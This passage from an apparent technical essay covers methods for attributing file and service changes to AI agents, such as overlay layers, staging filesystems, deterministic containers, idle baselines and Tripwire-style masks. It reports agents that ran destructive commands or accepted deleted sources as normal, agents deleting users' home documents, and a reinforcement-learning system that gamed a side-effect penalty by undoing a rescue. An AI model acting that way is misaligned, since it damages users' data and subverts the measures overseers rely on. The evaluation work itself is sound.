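| 9. Access times | not in the layer | not in the layer |
| 10. Deleted pip cache | in the layer | in the layer |

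The layer doesn't separate the agent's edits from the files its tools write for their own use. In the draft about `ef`, Lamprou and colleagues installed four npm packages, and each installation put between 7,391 and 8,565 files in the upper directory. If an agent installs one such package and edits one source file, the edit is one entry among thousands. The attribution is correct, since the agent's processes wrote all the files, but somebody still has to find the edit.

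The list can also contain files whose contents did not change. If a tool rewrites a file with the same text, the upper directory gains a copy identical to the original. Comparing each copy with the original finds these entries so they can be removed. A renamed file appears as a deletion and an addition, because the layer records only the result.

A more serious problem is that the layer misses some changes. The PostgreSQL server in change 7 runs outside it, so if the agent deleted a customer table through that server, the upper directory would stay empty. Moving the server into the container solves this, but then the layer also holds pages that the server rewrites on its own, such as when it sets hint bits. The agent can still act outside the layer in other ways, such as by sending an email. Lamprou and colleagues intended `try` to contain accidents, and they explicitly exclude programs that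 deliberately bypass it.

### Separating one command from the next

An upper directory shows what changed during a session but not which command changed it. Adding a new layer for every command would show this, but an agent's session can include hundreds of commands. When Zhong and colleagues stacked OverlayFS layers to imitate repeated snapshots, creating files became slower as the layers accumulated, and the kernel didn't allow much more than 50.

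Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that avoids the stack. It puts new file contents in a separate store and maps each path to a file in the store, a file on the real disk, or nothing if the agent has deleted it. Renaming a large directory therefore changes the map without copying any files. They call this approach staging because nothing reaches the real disk until the user commits the changes.

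YoloFS also keeps a journal of each path that a process stages, renames or deletes. It takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal, so the entries between two markers show what happened while one command ran. If one command creates a temporary file and the next deletes it, the upper directory of an ordinary layer no longer contains the file, but the journal still has both steps. If an agent returns to an earlier snapshot, the journal also keeps the abandoned steps.

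Markers separate changes by when they happened, which doesn't always match what caused them. If the agent starts a development server with one command and the server writes a cache file during the next, the file appears under the wrong command, though attributing it to the agent is still correct.

This kind of record captures changes that most agents' own records miss. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage. Three of the six agent frameworks they examined track changes made with their built-in editing tools but not those made through the shell.

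They then tested whether seeing the changes helps an agent notice damage. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does something destructive. In one, a code formatter also deletes documentation, and in another, a program that checks code for errors deletes source files. Some of the commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code the agent did not have. They did not tell the agent to look for damage. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command and could undo the changes.

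| Agent | Outcome in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | undid the damage in 8, accepted it in 3 |
| Claude Code | asked the user first in 1, did the damage in 10 |
| Copilot | asked the user first in 1, did the damage in 10 |
| Gemini | did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | asked in all 11 to run the command outside its sandbox |

*Benchmark methodology and results*, a summary on the YoloFS website, gives the score as 11 out of 11 with YoloFS and 0 out of 11 for every other agent. This exaggerates the difference in what the agents noticed. In three tasks with YoloFS, Claude Code saw the damaging changes but considered them normal and accepted them. In one, it remarked that the source directory was gone and assumed deployment worked that way. The changes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot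 each recognised one dangerous command by inspecting it beforehand. Codex's questions hardly count as noticing, because it asked only after its sandbox had blocked the command, and the user had no way of knowing what the command would do. A fairer comparison for Claude Code is therefore 8 tasks with YoloFS against 1 without.

The experiment also provides little evidence about finding damage among background changes. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. An agent that has just installed an npm package would have to spot two deleted documents among thousands of new files.

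### Changes on remote services

Neither `try` nor YoloFS can hold back a change to a remote database or calendar. Planarian, a program by Guo and colleagues, fills part of this gap. It runs an agent's tools and can return both the local machine and remote services to an earlier state. The agent's local commands run in a container, and its requests to outside services go through a proxy, an intermediary program that logs each request and determines how to reverse it.

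For a database, the proxy turns each change into a single transaction with three steps. It logs the old values of the rows that the agent's statement is about to change, runs the statement, and logs the keys of the rows it affected. The log therefore attributes remote changes to the agent about as precisely as a layer does for files. The proxy undoes these changes by working backwards through the log, and it rejects any request that it can't reverse.

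The proxy handles only requests made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside services. If the agent runs a test program that opens its own connection to the database, those queries bypass the proxy. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent uses. If a colleague does change it, restoring an old value could erase that later edit.

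Planarian also prevents a snapshot from mixing states from different moments. It waits for running commands to finish, freezes every process in the container, records the processes' memory and the files, and notes the current position in the log of remote requests. The filesystem is copy-on-write, so this step copies no file contents. In nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for a method that copied everything. With a remote database, Planarian added 3%. This overhead is low enough for an evaluator to produce a state diff for every tool call instead of one for the whole session.

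### Making the same commands give the same files

Two isolated runs can still differ, as Solarin's repeated container builds showed. A container takes sources of variation such as the clock, random numbers and file order from the host machine.

Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Containers*, removed most of these sources with DetTrace. Inside a DetTrace container, the final state of the files depends only on the state at the start and on the program that runs. In symbols,

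*s₁* = *F*(*s₀*, *c*),

where *s₀* is the starting filesystem, *c* is the list of commands and *s₁* is the result. The time of day and the order in which the kernel happens to run processes do not appear in the formula. If an agent's session worked like this, the but-for test would be simple. One would compute *F*(*s₀*, no commands), read off *u\** for every file and compare it with the actual result.

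DetTrace gets this effect by stopping every process at each system call whose answer could vary and giving it a predictable answer instead.

| Source of variation | What a program inside DetTrace gets |
|---|---|
| Clock | the number of times the process has asked for the time |
| Random numbers | values from a generator with a fixed starting point (seed) |
| Modification times | 0 for files in the starting image, and a rising count for new files |
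| Access and status change times | 0 |
| Inode numbers | numbers that DetTrace assigns itself |
| Order of names in a directory | sorted by name |
| Timers | immediate expiry |
| Processes running at the same time | system calls one at a time, in a repeatable order |

Modification times can't all be 0 because some build scripts create a file, compare its modification time with an older file's, and stop if the two times are inconsistent.

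Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace on packages from Debian 7, a version of Linux from 2013, before Debian's developers began to remove differences between builds by hand. They built each package twice, deliberately changing the time, the number of processors, the directory and other conditions between builds. Without DetTrace, none of the 15,761 packages that could build were identical both times, because the archive format includes timestamps. Stripping those timestamps made 3,803 (24.1%) identical. With DetTrace, 12,130 (77%) built successfully, all of them identically, and the rest failed to build or ran out of time. The successful builds included 8,688 of the 11,958 packages that stripping timestamps had not fixed. The team also built 1,000 of the successful packages on two different machines. All of them matched, although DetTrace first needed a correction because the machines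 reported different sizes for the same directory.

Builds took 3.49 times as long on average. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls, and one scientific program that mostly calculates ran less than 2% slower.

DetTrace could not run the example session because it doesn't support sockets, the connections programs use to communicate over a network or with a local server. Both `npm install` and the test that queries PostgreSQL need sockets. Meta (2022) describes DetTrace's successor, Hermit, as the first practical deterministic operating system. Hermit runs on an ordinary Linux kernel and, like DetTrace, intercepts system calls and translates them for that kernel.

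Perfect determinism guarantees the same result for the same commands, but a small change in the commands can still cause many differences. If the agent creates one extra file early in a session, DetTrace's count for modification times goes up by one, so every file created later has a different time than it would have had without the agent. The same happens with random numbers if several programs draw from one sequence and the agent's command takes a value. Under the but-for test, the agent caused these differences, just as it caused the shop program's order to become row 502, but they are no more interesting than ordinary noise.

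The language model also adds variation because it may choose different commands each time. To control for this, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's tool calls once and replayed them on each system they compared. This method shows how a machine responds to fixed commands, but not what the agent would have done if it had seen a different response.

### Fixing the starting files and the network

A deterministic run still needs the same starting files each time. In the mailing-list reply *Research on Reproducible Builds*, Navarro Leija (2020) advised DetTrace users to download one filesystem image and use it as the standard starting point. Navarro Leija called this a bit clunky but knew of no other way to make the starting files uniform.

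Packages that the agent installs later also have to stay the same, and a lockfile alone can't ensure this. Navarro Leija and colleagues therefore installed packages from a copy of Debian's archive on a local disk. In the example session, change 4 would be the same next week as today if the npm registry were copied locally and the agent asked for the same packages.

An evaluator who can't copy a whole service can record its responses. A proxy stores each request and response from the first run, then returns the stored response when a later run sends the same request. This works well for replaying fixed commands but badly for a live agent. If the agent tries to install a different package, the proxy has no stored response, and the evaluator must either let the request through to the real network or let it fail. Some benchmarks, such as Agent-Diff, instead run replicas of the services, which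 can respond to requests that nobody anticipated.

A tool can also record everything that could vary, including the clock and the random numbers, and feed it back to the program on a later run. Mozilla's rr does this for debugging. Navarro Leija and colleagues tried rr on 81 package builds. It crashed on 46 because of a known bug, and the other 35 took 5.8 times as long on average. Such a recording reproduces one session exactly, but it can't supply *u\**, because it contains only the results of system calls that the programs made.

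### Realism

The main objection to all this control is that people don't use agents on quiet, freshly installed machines. Zhong and colleagues point out that containers and virtual machines leave out the user's settings, tools and data. This seems to matter, since 42% of the reports with a known location in their collection of incidents involved damage outside the project, including personal documents that agents deleted from home directories. A container that holds only the project's source code has no such documents, so an agent would look safer there than it is. The container also has no sync daemon, so an evaluator couldn't see how the agent reacts when its edit to `/etc/app.conf` disappears.

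Results from uncontrolled machines are hard to compare. If one agent's session overlaps with the daily package job and another's doesn't, their state diffs will differ partly by chance. Repeating the sessions many times reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of one machine always being busier or having older software.

The reply is convincing for comparing agents, and much of the objection is about what evaluators put in the image. They can add a home directory with documents, realistic settings and a database server, and even run a sync daemon at fixed times. A sandbox is no use for finding out what an agent did on somebody's own computer, and a layer over the real disk is better for that. Even the layer is not fully realistic, because programs under `try` can't switch to another user account or send signals to processes outside.

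Deterministic execution is less realistic than isolation. If the clock only counts how many times a program has read it, it may never advance by 30 minutes, and a job that replaces files older than that may never replace any. Starting from a fixed image and installing packages from a local copy don't change how programs behave in this way, so they are better first steps for an agent's session. Full determinism better suits rerunning a single command whose output varies for no obvious reason.

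## Baseline runs in which the agent does nothing

Few people can stop their computer from making its own changes while an agent works on it, but they can run a copy of it without the agent and see what still changes. This baseline run estimates *u\**, the value each file would have had without the agent, which the but-for test compares with the file's actual value. The estimate is good if the two runs match in everything except the agent's actions.

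### Subtracting one state diff from another

Forensic examiners compare copies of a disk from different dates to find out what somebody did in between. *A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* (Garfinkel, Nelson and Young, 2012) describes what these comparisons have in common. The examiner takes a baseline image and a final image of the disk and extracts features from each, such as files with their names, contents and timestamps. A program then lists the operations that would turn the first set of features into the second, such as creating, deleting, moving or renaming a file. The strategy also allows for two final images with a common baseline. A baseline run fits this form because the agent's machine and the idle one start from the same snapshot.

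Garfinkel and colleagues' case study had no idle copy. It used a staged criminal case at a fictional company, for which researchers copied the employees' disks every day. One employee, Jo, had 24,131 files on her computer at the start of 12 November 2009. By the end of 20 November, the computer had gained 8,546 new files and lost 1,900, and another 1,011 had new contents. Software updates and Windows background activity seemed to account for most of these changes. Garfinkel and colleagues knew that the investigators wanted pictures, so they could filter for names ending in `.jpg`, which left a little over 300 files. Somebody checking an agent's session often doesn't know what kind of file to look for.

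With an idle copy, no such knowledge is necessary. Let *D*(agent) be the set of changes during the agent's session and *D₁*, …, *Dₙ* the sets of changes in *n* idle runs. The method attributes to the agent

*D*(agent) ∖ (*D₁* ∪ *D₂* ∪ … ∪ *Dₙ*),

which is every change in the agent's session that appears in none of the idle runs. In the example session, the sync daemon rewrites `/etc/app.conf` in both copies, so the subtraction removes change 8. An idle copy doesn't edit `src/date.js` or delete the whole of pip's cache, so changes 1 and 10 remain.

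### The do-nothing branch

Adegbehingbe and Jones (2019), in *Improved Decay Tolerant Inference of Previously Uninstalled Computer Applications*, used this method to find out which files an application leaves on a Windows computer. After somebody uninstalls a program, fragments of its deleted files stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. A catalogue of known fragments can therefore reveal that the program was once there. To build one, Adegbehingbe and Jones had to separate each application's files from those that Windows creates by itself, and they did so with virtual machines:

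1. Clone the virtual machine.
2. Install the application in one copy while the other, the "do-nothing" branch, runs undisturbed.
3. Suspend both copies and compare each disk with the disk from before the installation.
4. Remove from the application's list every change that the idle copy's list also contains.
5. Clone the application's copy again and repeat the procedure for opening, closing and uninstalling the application, and for restarting the machine.

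They kept only the newly created files among the remaining changes. This excluded the Windows event logs, to which almost any program adds entries. They then divided the files into 512-byte sectors, stored a hash of each sector, and discarded sectors that also occur in a clean Windows installation.

Adegbehingbe and Jones covered 16 applications, including Chrome, Microsoft Office and a keylogger (a program that records what someone types). They ran each one on at least one of three systems (Windows XP, 32-bit Windows 7 and 64-bit Windows 7), which made 29 pairs of application and system. Jones and other colleagues had already built a catalogue for the same pairs with a simpler filter, which kept only files whose path contained a keyword such as "firefox". Adegbehingbe and Jones compared that catalogue with their own on 12 test disks.

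| | Do-nothing branch | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the catalogue | 33,371 | 13,832 |
| Sectors in the catalogue | 24,519,452 | 8,229,460 |
| Chrome sectors found on a disk after its removal | 1,280,272 | 597,655 |
| Keylogger sectors found on Pat's computer | 308 | 20 |
| Keylogger sectors found on Jo's computer | 265 | 1 |
| Keylogger sectors found on Charlie's computer | 124 | 1 |

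The do-nothing branch kept 2.4 times as many files as the keyword filter, because applications also write to folders that don't include their name. A keyword filter would be even less useful for an agent, because the agent's changes have no name in common.

It is less clear how much background the method left in. The last three rows come from the same staged case as Jo's disk above. Adegbehingbe and Jones present the 308 sectors found on Pat's computer as a success, since the keylogger was active there for two days before its removal. But they don't mention a keylogger on Jo's or Charlie's computer, and their catalogue found nearly as many sectors on one of these and a good part of that number on the other. The old catalogue found far fewer sectors but distinguished Pat's computer from the other two much better.

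The entries for the compression program WinRAR are also suspicious. The entry for 64-bit Windows 7 has 36,947 sectors, or about 19 megabytes, while the 32-bit entry has 641,637, or about 329 megabytes. The difference is probably due to some large files that Windows created in the application's copy but not in the idle one. Adegbehingbe and Jones reviewed the remaining files by hand and judged that they belonged to the applications, but did not give an error rate.

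### How many idle runs are enough

A single idle run shows only the background changes that happened to occur in it. Suppose a change appears in a share *p* of idle runs, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

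| Background change | *p* for a 12-minute run | Runs for a 95% chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sync daemon, every ten minutes | 1 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Appears in one run in 20 | 1/20 | 59 | 12 hours |
| Daily timer | 1/120 | 358 | 3 days |
| Weekly timer | 1/840 | 2,515 | 3 weeks |

The figures for timers assume that each run starts at a random time. Back-to-back runs do better because 120 of them cover a whole day, so a daily job must fall in one of them.

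Rare background changes can cause frequent errors if there are many kinds of them. Suppose a machine has 100 kinds, each of which appears in 1% of sessions, so that a session contains one on average. After 59 idle runs, the chance that a given kind has still not appeared is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. About once every two sessions, then, a background change would occur that the baseline runs had never shown, and subtracting the baseline would leave it counted as the agent's.

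More idle runs reduce false attributions but cause an evaluator to miss more of the agent's changes. If the agent refreshes the package lists, and the evaluator subtracts every path that changed in any of 358 idle runs, there is a 95% chance that the agent's refresh disappears from the report. Keeping the counts is better, because a reader who sees "changed in 3 of 358 idle runs" can tell that a background process could have made the change but probably didn't.

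A clone that runs at the same time as the agent largely avoids the problem for jobs that depend on the clock. If a daily timer fires at 10:07, it fires in both copies, so one idle run replaces 358. Both copies also get the same versions from the npm registry. The clone should include the memory of running processes as well as the disk, because the scheduler has already chosen the random delay for Debian's package job and keeps it in memory. A freshly booted copy chooses a new delay, so its job may start hours earlier or later.

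Simultaneous clones still differ where a program draws a random number after the cloning, or where a job starts so close to 10:12 that only one copy finishes it. They also share an identity, so both may log in to the same sync server with the same password, and a job that emails a report at 10:10 will send it twice. The evaluator can prevent the second email by blocking one copy's outgoing traffic, but this makes the copies less alike.

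### What counts as doing nothing

An idle run can leave out both the model and its harness, or only the model. A harness may write a session log, open network connections and start a shell before the model chooses its first command. If the idle run uses a bare machine, subtracting its changes from those in the agent's run leaves all of this harness activity counted as the agent's. If the idle run uses the harness with a stand-in model that never issues a command, the subtraction removes this activity and leaves the effects of the model's choices. Somebody cleaning up a computer after an agent needs the first baseline, while the second is better for comparing two models in the same harness.

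The stand-in could also run a harmless command occasionally, so that the baseline includes the traces any command leaves, such as an entry in the shell's history. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011) did something similar in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, which studied malicious programs in sandboxes. They started Notepad, Calculator, Minesweeper and Paint in each sandbox, recorded what happened, and ignored the same actions when a malicious program was running.

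Restarts are a harder case. In the last stage of their experiment, Adegbehingbe and Jones restarted the copy with the application but left the idle copy running, so any file that Windows creates at every restart would count as the application's. *Spike-Killer* (2026) describes a similar problem on a Windows workstation that someone cleaned up with a language model's help. The number of processes fell from 318 to 221, and available memory rose from 16.59 to 24.28 gigabytes. But the first measurement came after 46 hours of running and the second about eight minutes after a restart, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the cleanup and how much from the restart. Restarting a second copy without the cleanup would have shown the effect of the restart alone. If the agent itself decided to restart the machine, however, the idle copy should keep running, because the effects of the restart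 are then the agent's too.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Researchers who train AI systems to avoid side effects have examined the choice of baseline more closely. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, considered systems that learn from rewards and lose some reward for disturbing their surroundings. The penalty is proportional to *d*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*), the distance between the current state *sₜ* and a baseline state *s′ₜ*. They compared three baselines:

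- the starting state, *s₀*
- inaction, the state at time *t* if the system had done nothing since the start
- stepwise inaction, the state at time *t* if the system had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

One of their distance measures is relative reachability. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the system can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Then

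*d*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*) = the average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*s′ₜ*; *s*) − *R*(*sₜ*; *s*), 0).

A side-effect penalty can measure how many options the agent has closed off compared with the baseline, so the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. This measures the size of an effect, but the choice of baseline determines whether the effect is attributed to the agent.

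The first test was a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a side effect, even though the system did nothing to it. A system trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it. With either inaction baseline, the system left the dish alone.

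An ordinary state diff uses the starting state as its baseline. *Agent-Diff* (2026), the benchmark that runs replicas of office services, does the same and marks a task as failed if anything changes that the task's author did not list. This is reasonable in a sandbox where nothing else runs, but on the machine in the example, every agent would fail because the system log changes.

In the second test, the system earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it toward the edge. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an unbroken vase kept counting as a deviation from inaction. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It never did this with stepwise inaction. Krakovna and colleagues ran these tests in tiny grid worlds, with a perfect simulator to predict what inaction would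 lead to.

The two inaction baselines can attribute different changes to the agent. Suppose the agent renames a configuration file at 10:03 and restores the name at 10:10. At 10:12, the file has the same name as in a copy that was idle throughout, so that baseline shows no change. A stepwise baseline shows both changes and the command responsible for each.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. A copy made at 10:08, after the test inserts a row but before the server writes it to the data file (change 7), already has the row in memory. The copy also writes the row at 10:09, so the subtraction removes that write as background. Adegbehingbe and Jones's do-nothing branch has the same weakness because they made a new clone before each stage. If an application installs an update service, the service also runs in the next stage's idle copy, and the files it creates there look as if Windows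 created them.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts, which continue both the real state and the baseline without further actions after the step in question and compare what happens later. But they point out a problem that rollouts don't solve. If a system is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so spilling the coffee while driving isn't counted as a side effect. Likewise, if an agent has started a program that is emptying a directory, deleting one of the files by hand makes no difference compared with doing nothing at that point.

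### Forking a running machine before each command

A stepwise baseline for an agent's session requires a copy of the running machine for every command, which until recently was too slow to be practical. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Nvidia that forks a running container, splitting it into two independent copies that continue from the same point. Each copy has the same processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share all memory until one of them writes to it, and then only the affected page (4 kilobytes) is copied. The program works on an ordinary kernel without administrator rights.

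Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested forking with a chip-design program whose state usually takes a long time to save and reload. Forking took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5 for one design and 3.01 seconds instead of 185.7 for a larger one. Six copies of the first design's session, after each had done some work of its own, used 12.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 27.9.

At about one second per fork, an agent's session with 100 commands would take at most two minutes longer. This makes a full set of rollouts possible:

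1. Fork the machine before the first command and leave the copy idle until 10:12. This is branch 0, the ordinary inaction baseline.
2. Fork it again after each command *k*, and leave that copy, branch *k*, idle until 10:12.
3. At 10:12, compare each branch with the one before it.

The difference between branch *k* − 1 and branch *k* is the effect of command *k* on the final state, including delayed effects. If command 30 inserts the database row at 10:04 and the server writes it to the data file five minutes later, the row is in branch 30's data file but not in branch 29's.

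Most of the computing load comes from keeping the branches running. TimeTravelContainer can pause a branch to free the processor, but a paused branch accumulates no background changes, so it is useless as a baseline. By the end of the session, 100 copies of every daemon would be competing for the processor. An evaluator could limit this by forking only before commands that install or delete something. Guo, Zhang and colleagues designed the program for agents that explore several alternatives at once and did not test it for attribution.

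*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an even faster method, which requires a special kernel module. It saves the state of a sandbox in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for its model, and returns to a saved state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. It is this fast because a typical step in their coding tasks changed only about 0.005% of the filesystem and 12.2% of the processes' memory. Dong and colleagues had to keep the connection to the language model outside the saved processes, because a process can be copied safely only if it has no long-lived connections to the outside. Saved states also don't replace branches that run simultaneously, because if a state saved at 10:00 is restored an hour later, the clock shows 11:00 and different timers fire.

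### Files that both the agent and the machine change

Subtraction works well when the agent and background processes change different files. When they change the same file, the result depends on whether the program ignores every path that changed in the idle copy or compares the final values in the two copies.

| What happened by 10:12 | Subtracting paths | Comparing final values |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's copy changed (change 1) | reports the file | reports the file |
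| Both copies changed in the same way (change 8) | removes the file | finds no difference |
| Both copies changed in different ways (change 5) | removes the file | reports the file |
| Only the idle copy changed (a late log rotation) | reports nothing | reports the file |

In the third row, subtracting paths discards the 15 log lines about the agent's commands along with the other 25. Comparing final values is the better method because it follows the but-for test. But it also reports files that would differ between any two runs, such as logs, where even two idle copies record different process numbers and slightly different times. Evaluators can find these files by comparing two idle copies, then write rules to ignore them.

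The agent can also affect when background changes happen. For example, its compilation can delay the log rotation. Comparing the copies at 10:12 correctly shows this delay, because the idle copy rotates its logs on time. But if both copies run on one physical computer, the compilation may slow the idle copy as well. Both rotations are then late, and the comparison shows no difference. Reserving separate processor cores for each copy reduces this interference, though the two may still compete for the disk.

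It also helps to run another copy in which the agent is idle but the computer is under an artificial load, such as a program that only calculates. If that copy's logs also rotate late, any busy program would have had the same effect as the agent's compilation.

### When repeated runs differ

Attributing the changes in one session requires only an idle run that matches that session, even though the model's choice of commands varies between runs. That variation matters for claims about the agent in general, such as that one model leaves more files behind than another.

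Lindorfer and colleagues measured such variation while looking for malicious programs that behave harmlessly when they detect a sandbox. They compared programs' behaviour in four different sandboxes, running each of 1,686 programs three times in every sandbox. Even within a single sandbox, between 23% and 26% of the programs made at least one lasting change in one run that they did not make in another. These percentages exclude network activity and differences in user names and system-specific paths.

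A change that appears in 5% of runs has only a 14% chance of appearing in at least one of three runs, so the true share of programs that vary is probably higher than the measured share.

If any difference between two sandboxes had counted as evidence of evasion, 990 programs (59%) would have looked evasive. Lindorfer and colleagues instead used the variation within each sandbox as a yardstick. They measured the distance between two runs as

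1 − |*a* ∩ *b*| / |*a* ∪ *b*|,

where *a* and *b* are the sets of actions in each run. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For each pair of sandboxes, they took the largest distance between a run in one and a run in the other, then subtracted the largest distance between two runs in the same sandbox. A program counted as sensitive to its environment if the result exceeded 0.4 for any pair. Only 431 programs (26%) did. On 185 programs that they had classified by hand, this rule was right 99.5% of the time, but they had chosen the threshold on those same programs. They had no correct answers for the larger collection.

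The same score works for a group of agent runs and a group of idle runs. Suppose two agent runs differ by as much as 0.5, two idle runs by 0.2, and an agent run and an idle run by 0.9. The score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which measures how far the agent's effect exceeds the variation between runs. It doesn't identify which changes the agent caused, but the evaluator can look for those by comparing how often each change appears in the two groups.

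Fixing the random seed can hide the variation without making the result more general. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes two test runs that differ in whether an attack on an agent succeeded. Each run returns the same 400 verdicts every time it is repeated with its own seed. The paper lists several settings unrelated to the agent that can affect an evaluation, including the programming language's hash seed, the order in which the harness lists its tools, and the server that runs the model. An evaluator who repeats a session ten times with one seed may see no variation and could mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the agent. The repeated runs should therefore vary these settings in both the agent's group and the idle group.

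## Ignore lists, attribute masks and normalisation

Comparing two idle copies of a machine shows what varies without an agent, and an evaluator can turn the results into fixed rules. An ignore list contains paths or fields whose changes the report leaves out. An attribute mask does the same for individual attributes of a file, such as its modification time. Normalisation rewrites varying values, such as dates or random names, to a fixed form before the comparison, so they don't count as differences.

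Rules don't require a second machine and take almost no time to apply. But they filter out changes by kind without establishing who made them, so if the agent makes a change of a kind assumed to be background, it disappears from the report too.

### Tripwire's masks

Masks are central to Tripwire, the intruder-detection program by Kim and Spafford. It works in four steps:

1. The administrator writes a configuration file that lists files and directories and gives each one a mask. A directory's mask also applies to everything inside it.
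2. Tripwire records the attributes and hashes of these files in a baseline database, along with their masks.
3. At the next check, perhaps a day later, Tripwire records the files again and compares the two records.
4. It reports every added or deleted file. If a file has changed, it applies the mask to decide whether to report it.

A mask is a string in which letters and digits after a plus sign stand for attributes to report, and those after a minus sign stand for attributes to ignore. Kim and Spafford give the example `+pinugsm12-a`.

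| Symbol | Attribute | Does Tripwire report a change? |
|---|---|---|
| p | permissions | yes |
| i | inode number | yes |
| n | number of links (names that the file has) | yes |
| u | owner | yes |
| g | group | yes |
| s | size | yes |
| m | modification time | yes |
| 1, 2 | two hashes of the contents | yes |
| a | access time | no |

The hashes make it possible to ignore timestamps without missing changes to the contents, provided the hash function rarely gives different files the same value. When Kim and Spafford tried several functions on 254,686 files, a 16-bit checksum produced thousands of these collisions, while the 128-bit functions produced none.

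Administrators rarely have to write masks letter by letter, because Tripwire has templates for common kinds of file.

| Template | Changes it ignores | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | access time | program files |
| Log | size, access time, modification time, hashes | files that programs often rewrite |
| Growing log | access time, modification time, hashes, increases in size | files that should only get longer |

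Two more templates ignore nothing and everything.

In the example session, the growing-log template would hide the 40 new lines in `/var/log/syslog` (change 5) but still report a new owner, permissions or inode number. Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, explain that administrators expect a log's size to change but should be alarmed if these other attributes do. Log rotation makes the template less useful. After a rotation, `syslog` is a new, smaller file with a new inode number, so the report looks the same as it would if somebody had wiped the log.

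The template also misses some tampering. If the agent deletes 10 old lines from the log and the logging daemon adds 40 new ones, the file has still grown, and the template ignores its hash. A stricter check would store the log's length and hash at 10:00 and later hash only that many bytes from the start of the file. A different hash would mean the old part had changed.

### One filter for everything or a rule for each path

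Kim and Spafford considered a simpler design, in which the program lists every change and a global filter then removes the noise. They objected that it may be impossible to write general rules that remove the noise and keep the interesting events, and that a global rule can prevent an administrator from following an unusual local policy. Access times illustrate both problems. They are worthless for most files but are the whole point of a trap file, so no single rule suits every file.

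Tripwire therefore has a separate rule for each path, though the list can still be short. The sample configuration applies the read-only template to all of `/etc`, with a few exceptions. Three files that change often get the log template, and on one machine Tripwire skips the printer's directory. The prefix `=` makes Tripwire check the directory `/var/tmp` itself but not its contents.

These objections are convincing against global rules, but not against filtering after the comparison, which Tripwire does. An evaluator can store the full state diff and apply a separate rule to each path only when preparing the report. If a rule later turns out to be too broad, the changes it hid are still in the stored diff.

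The evidence for masks comes mostly from users' reports. By early 1994, thousands of sites used Tripwire, and Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven cases in which it had alerted administrators to an intruder. They had also received dozens of stories in which administrators found hundreds of changed program files and then learned that a colleague had changed them without telling anyone. Tripwire detected these changes correctly, but its database doesn't record who made them. Some later integrity monitors also identify the process responsible.

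None of this shows how many changes the masks hid. During a wave of break-ins in early 1994, Spafford asked publicly whether any site with Tripwire had been compromised, and no administrator reported a case. Kim and Spafford thought the most likely explanation was that people who install Tripwire are unusually careful about security. Purdue University's *Spafford wins ACSAC Cybersecurity Artifacts Competition and Impact Award* (2022) reports that the program won an award for its influence on security research and practice, 30 years after its release. This is good evidence that the approach is useful, but not that it rarely misses anything.

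### Treating every unlisted change as a failure

Tripwire's report goes to a person, who can dismiss a false alarm. In *Agent-Diff*, the benchmark that runs replicas of office services, a program turns the state diff directly into a score. Each service keeps its data in database tables. The benchmark copies every table before and after the agent's session and computes three sets:

- additions = *T*(after) ∖ *T*(before)
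- deletions = *T*(before) ∖ *T*(after)
- modifications = all pairs (*x*, *x′*) with the same primary key and *x* ≠ *x′*.

Here *T* is the set of rows in a table, *x* is a row before the session and *x′* a row after it. The primary key is the value that identifies a row, such as a message's ID. If the first two formulas compare whole rows, a modified row also appears as one deletion and one addition, so a program that uses them has to match rows by key first.

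Each task has a list of assertions, which describe the changes that should happen, and a list of ignored fields, such as `updated_at`, the time of a row's last update. The benchmark then applies what it calls a closed-world invariant. Every change must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. The score for a task is

*s* = *clean* × (number of assertions that hold),

where *clean* is 1 if the diff satisfies the invariant and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that satisfies all four assertions of a task therefore scores 4, but one unexplained change reduces this to 0.

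An incomplete list can therefore lower an agent's score considerably. Suppose the list omits a field that varies in 5% of runs, whatever the agent does. In one pass through the 224 tasks, about 11 would score zero through no fault of the agent (224 × 0.05 = 11.2). With ten such fields that vary independently, the share of affected runs would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

If the forgotten field affects all models equally, it lowers their scores without changing their order. But it might vary only when an agent uses a particular function of the service, and so could affect some models more than others. Without documentation, the two best models in *Agent-Diff* passed 76% and 74% of tasks. If the field affected 5% of the first model's runs and none of the second's, the first would drop to about 72%, below the second.

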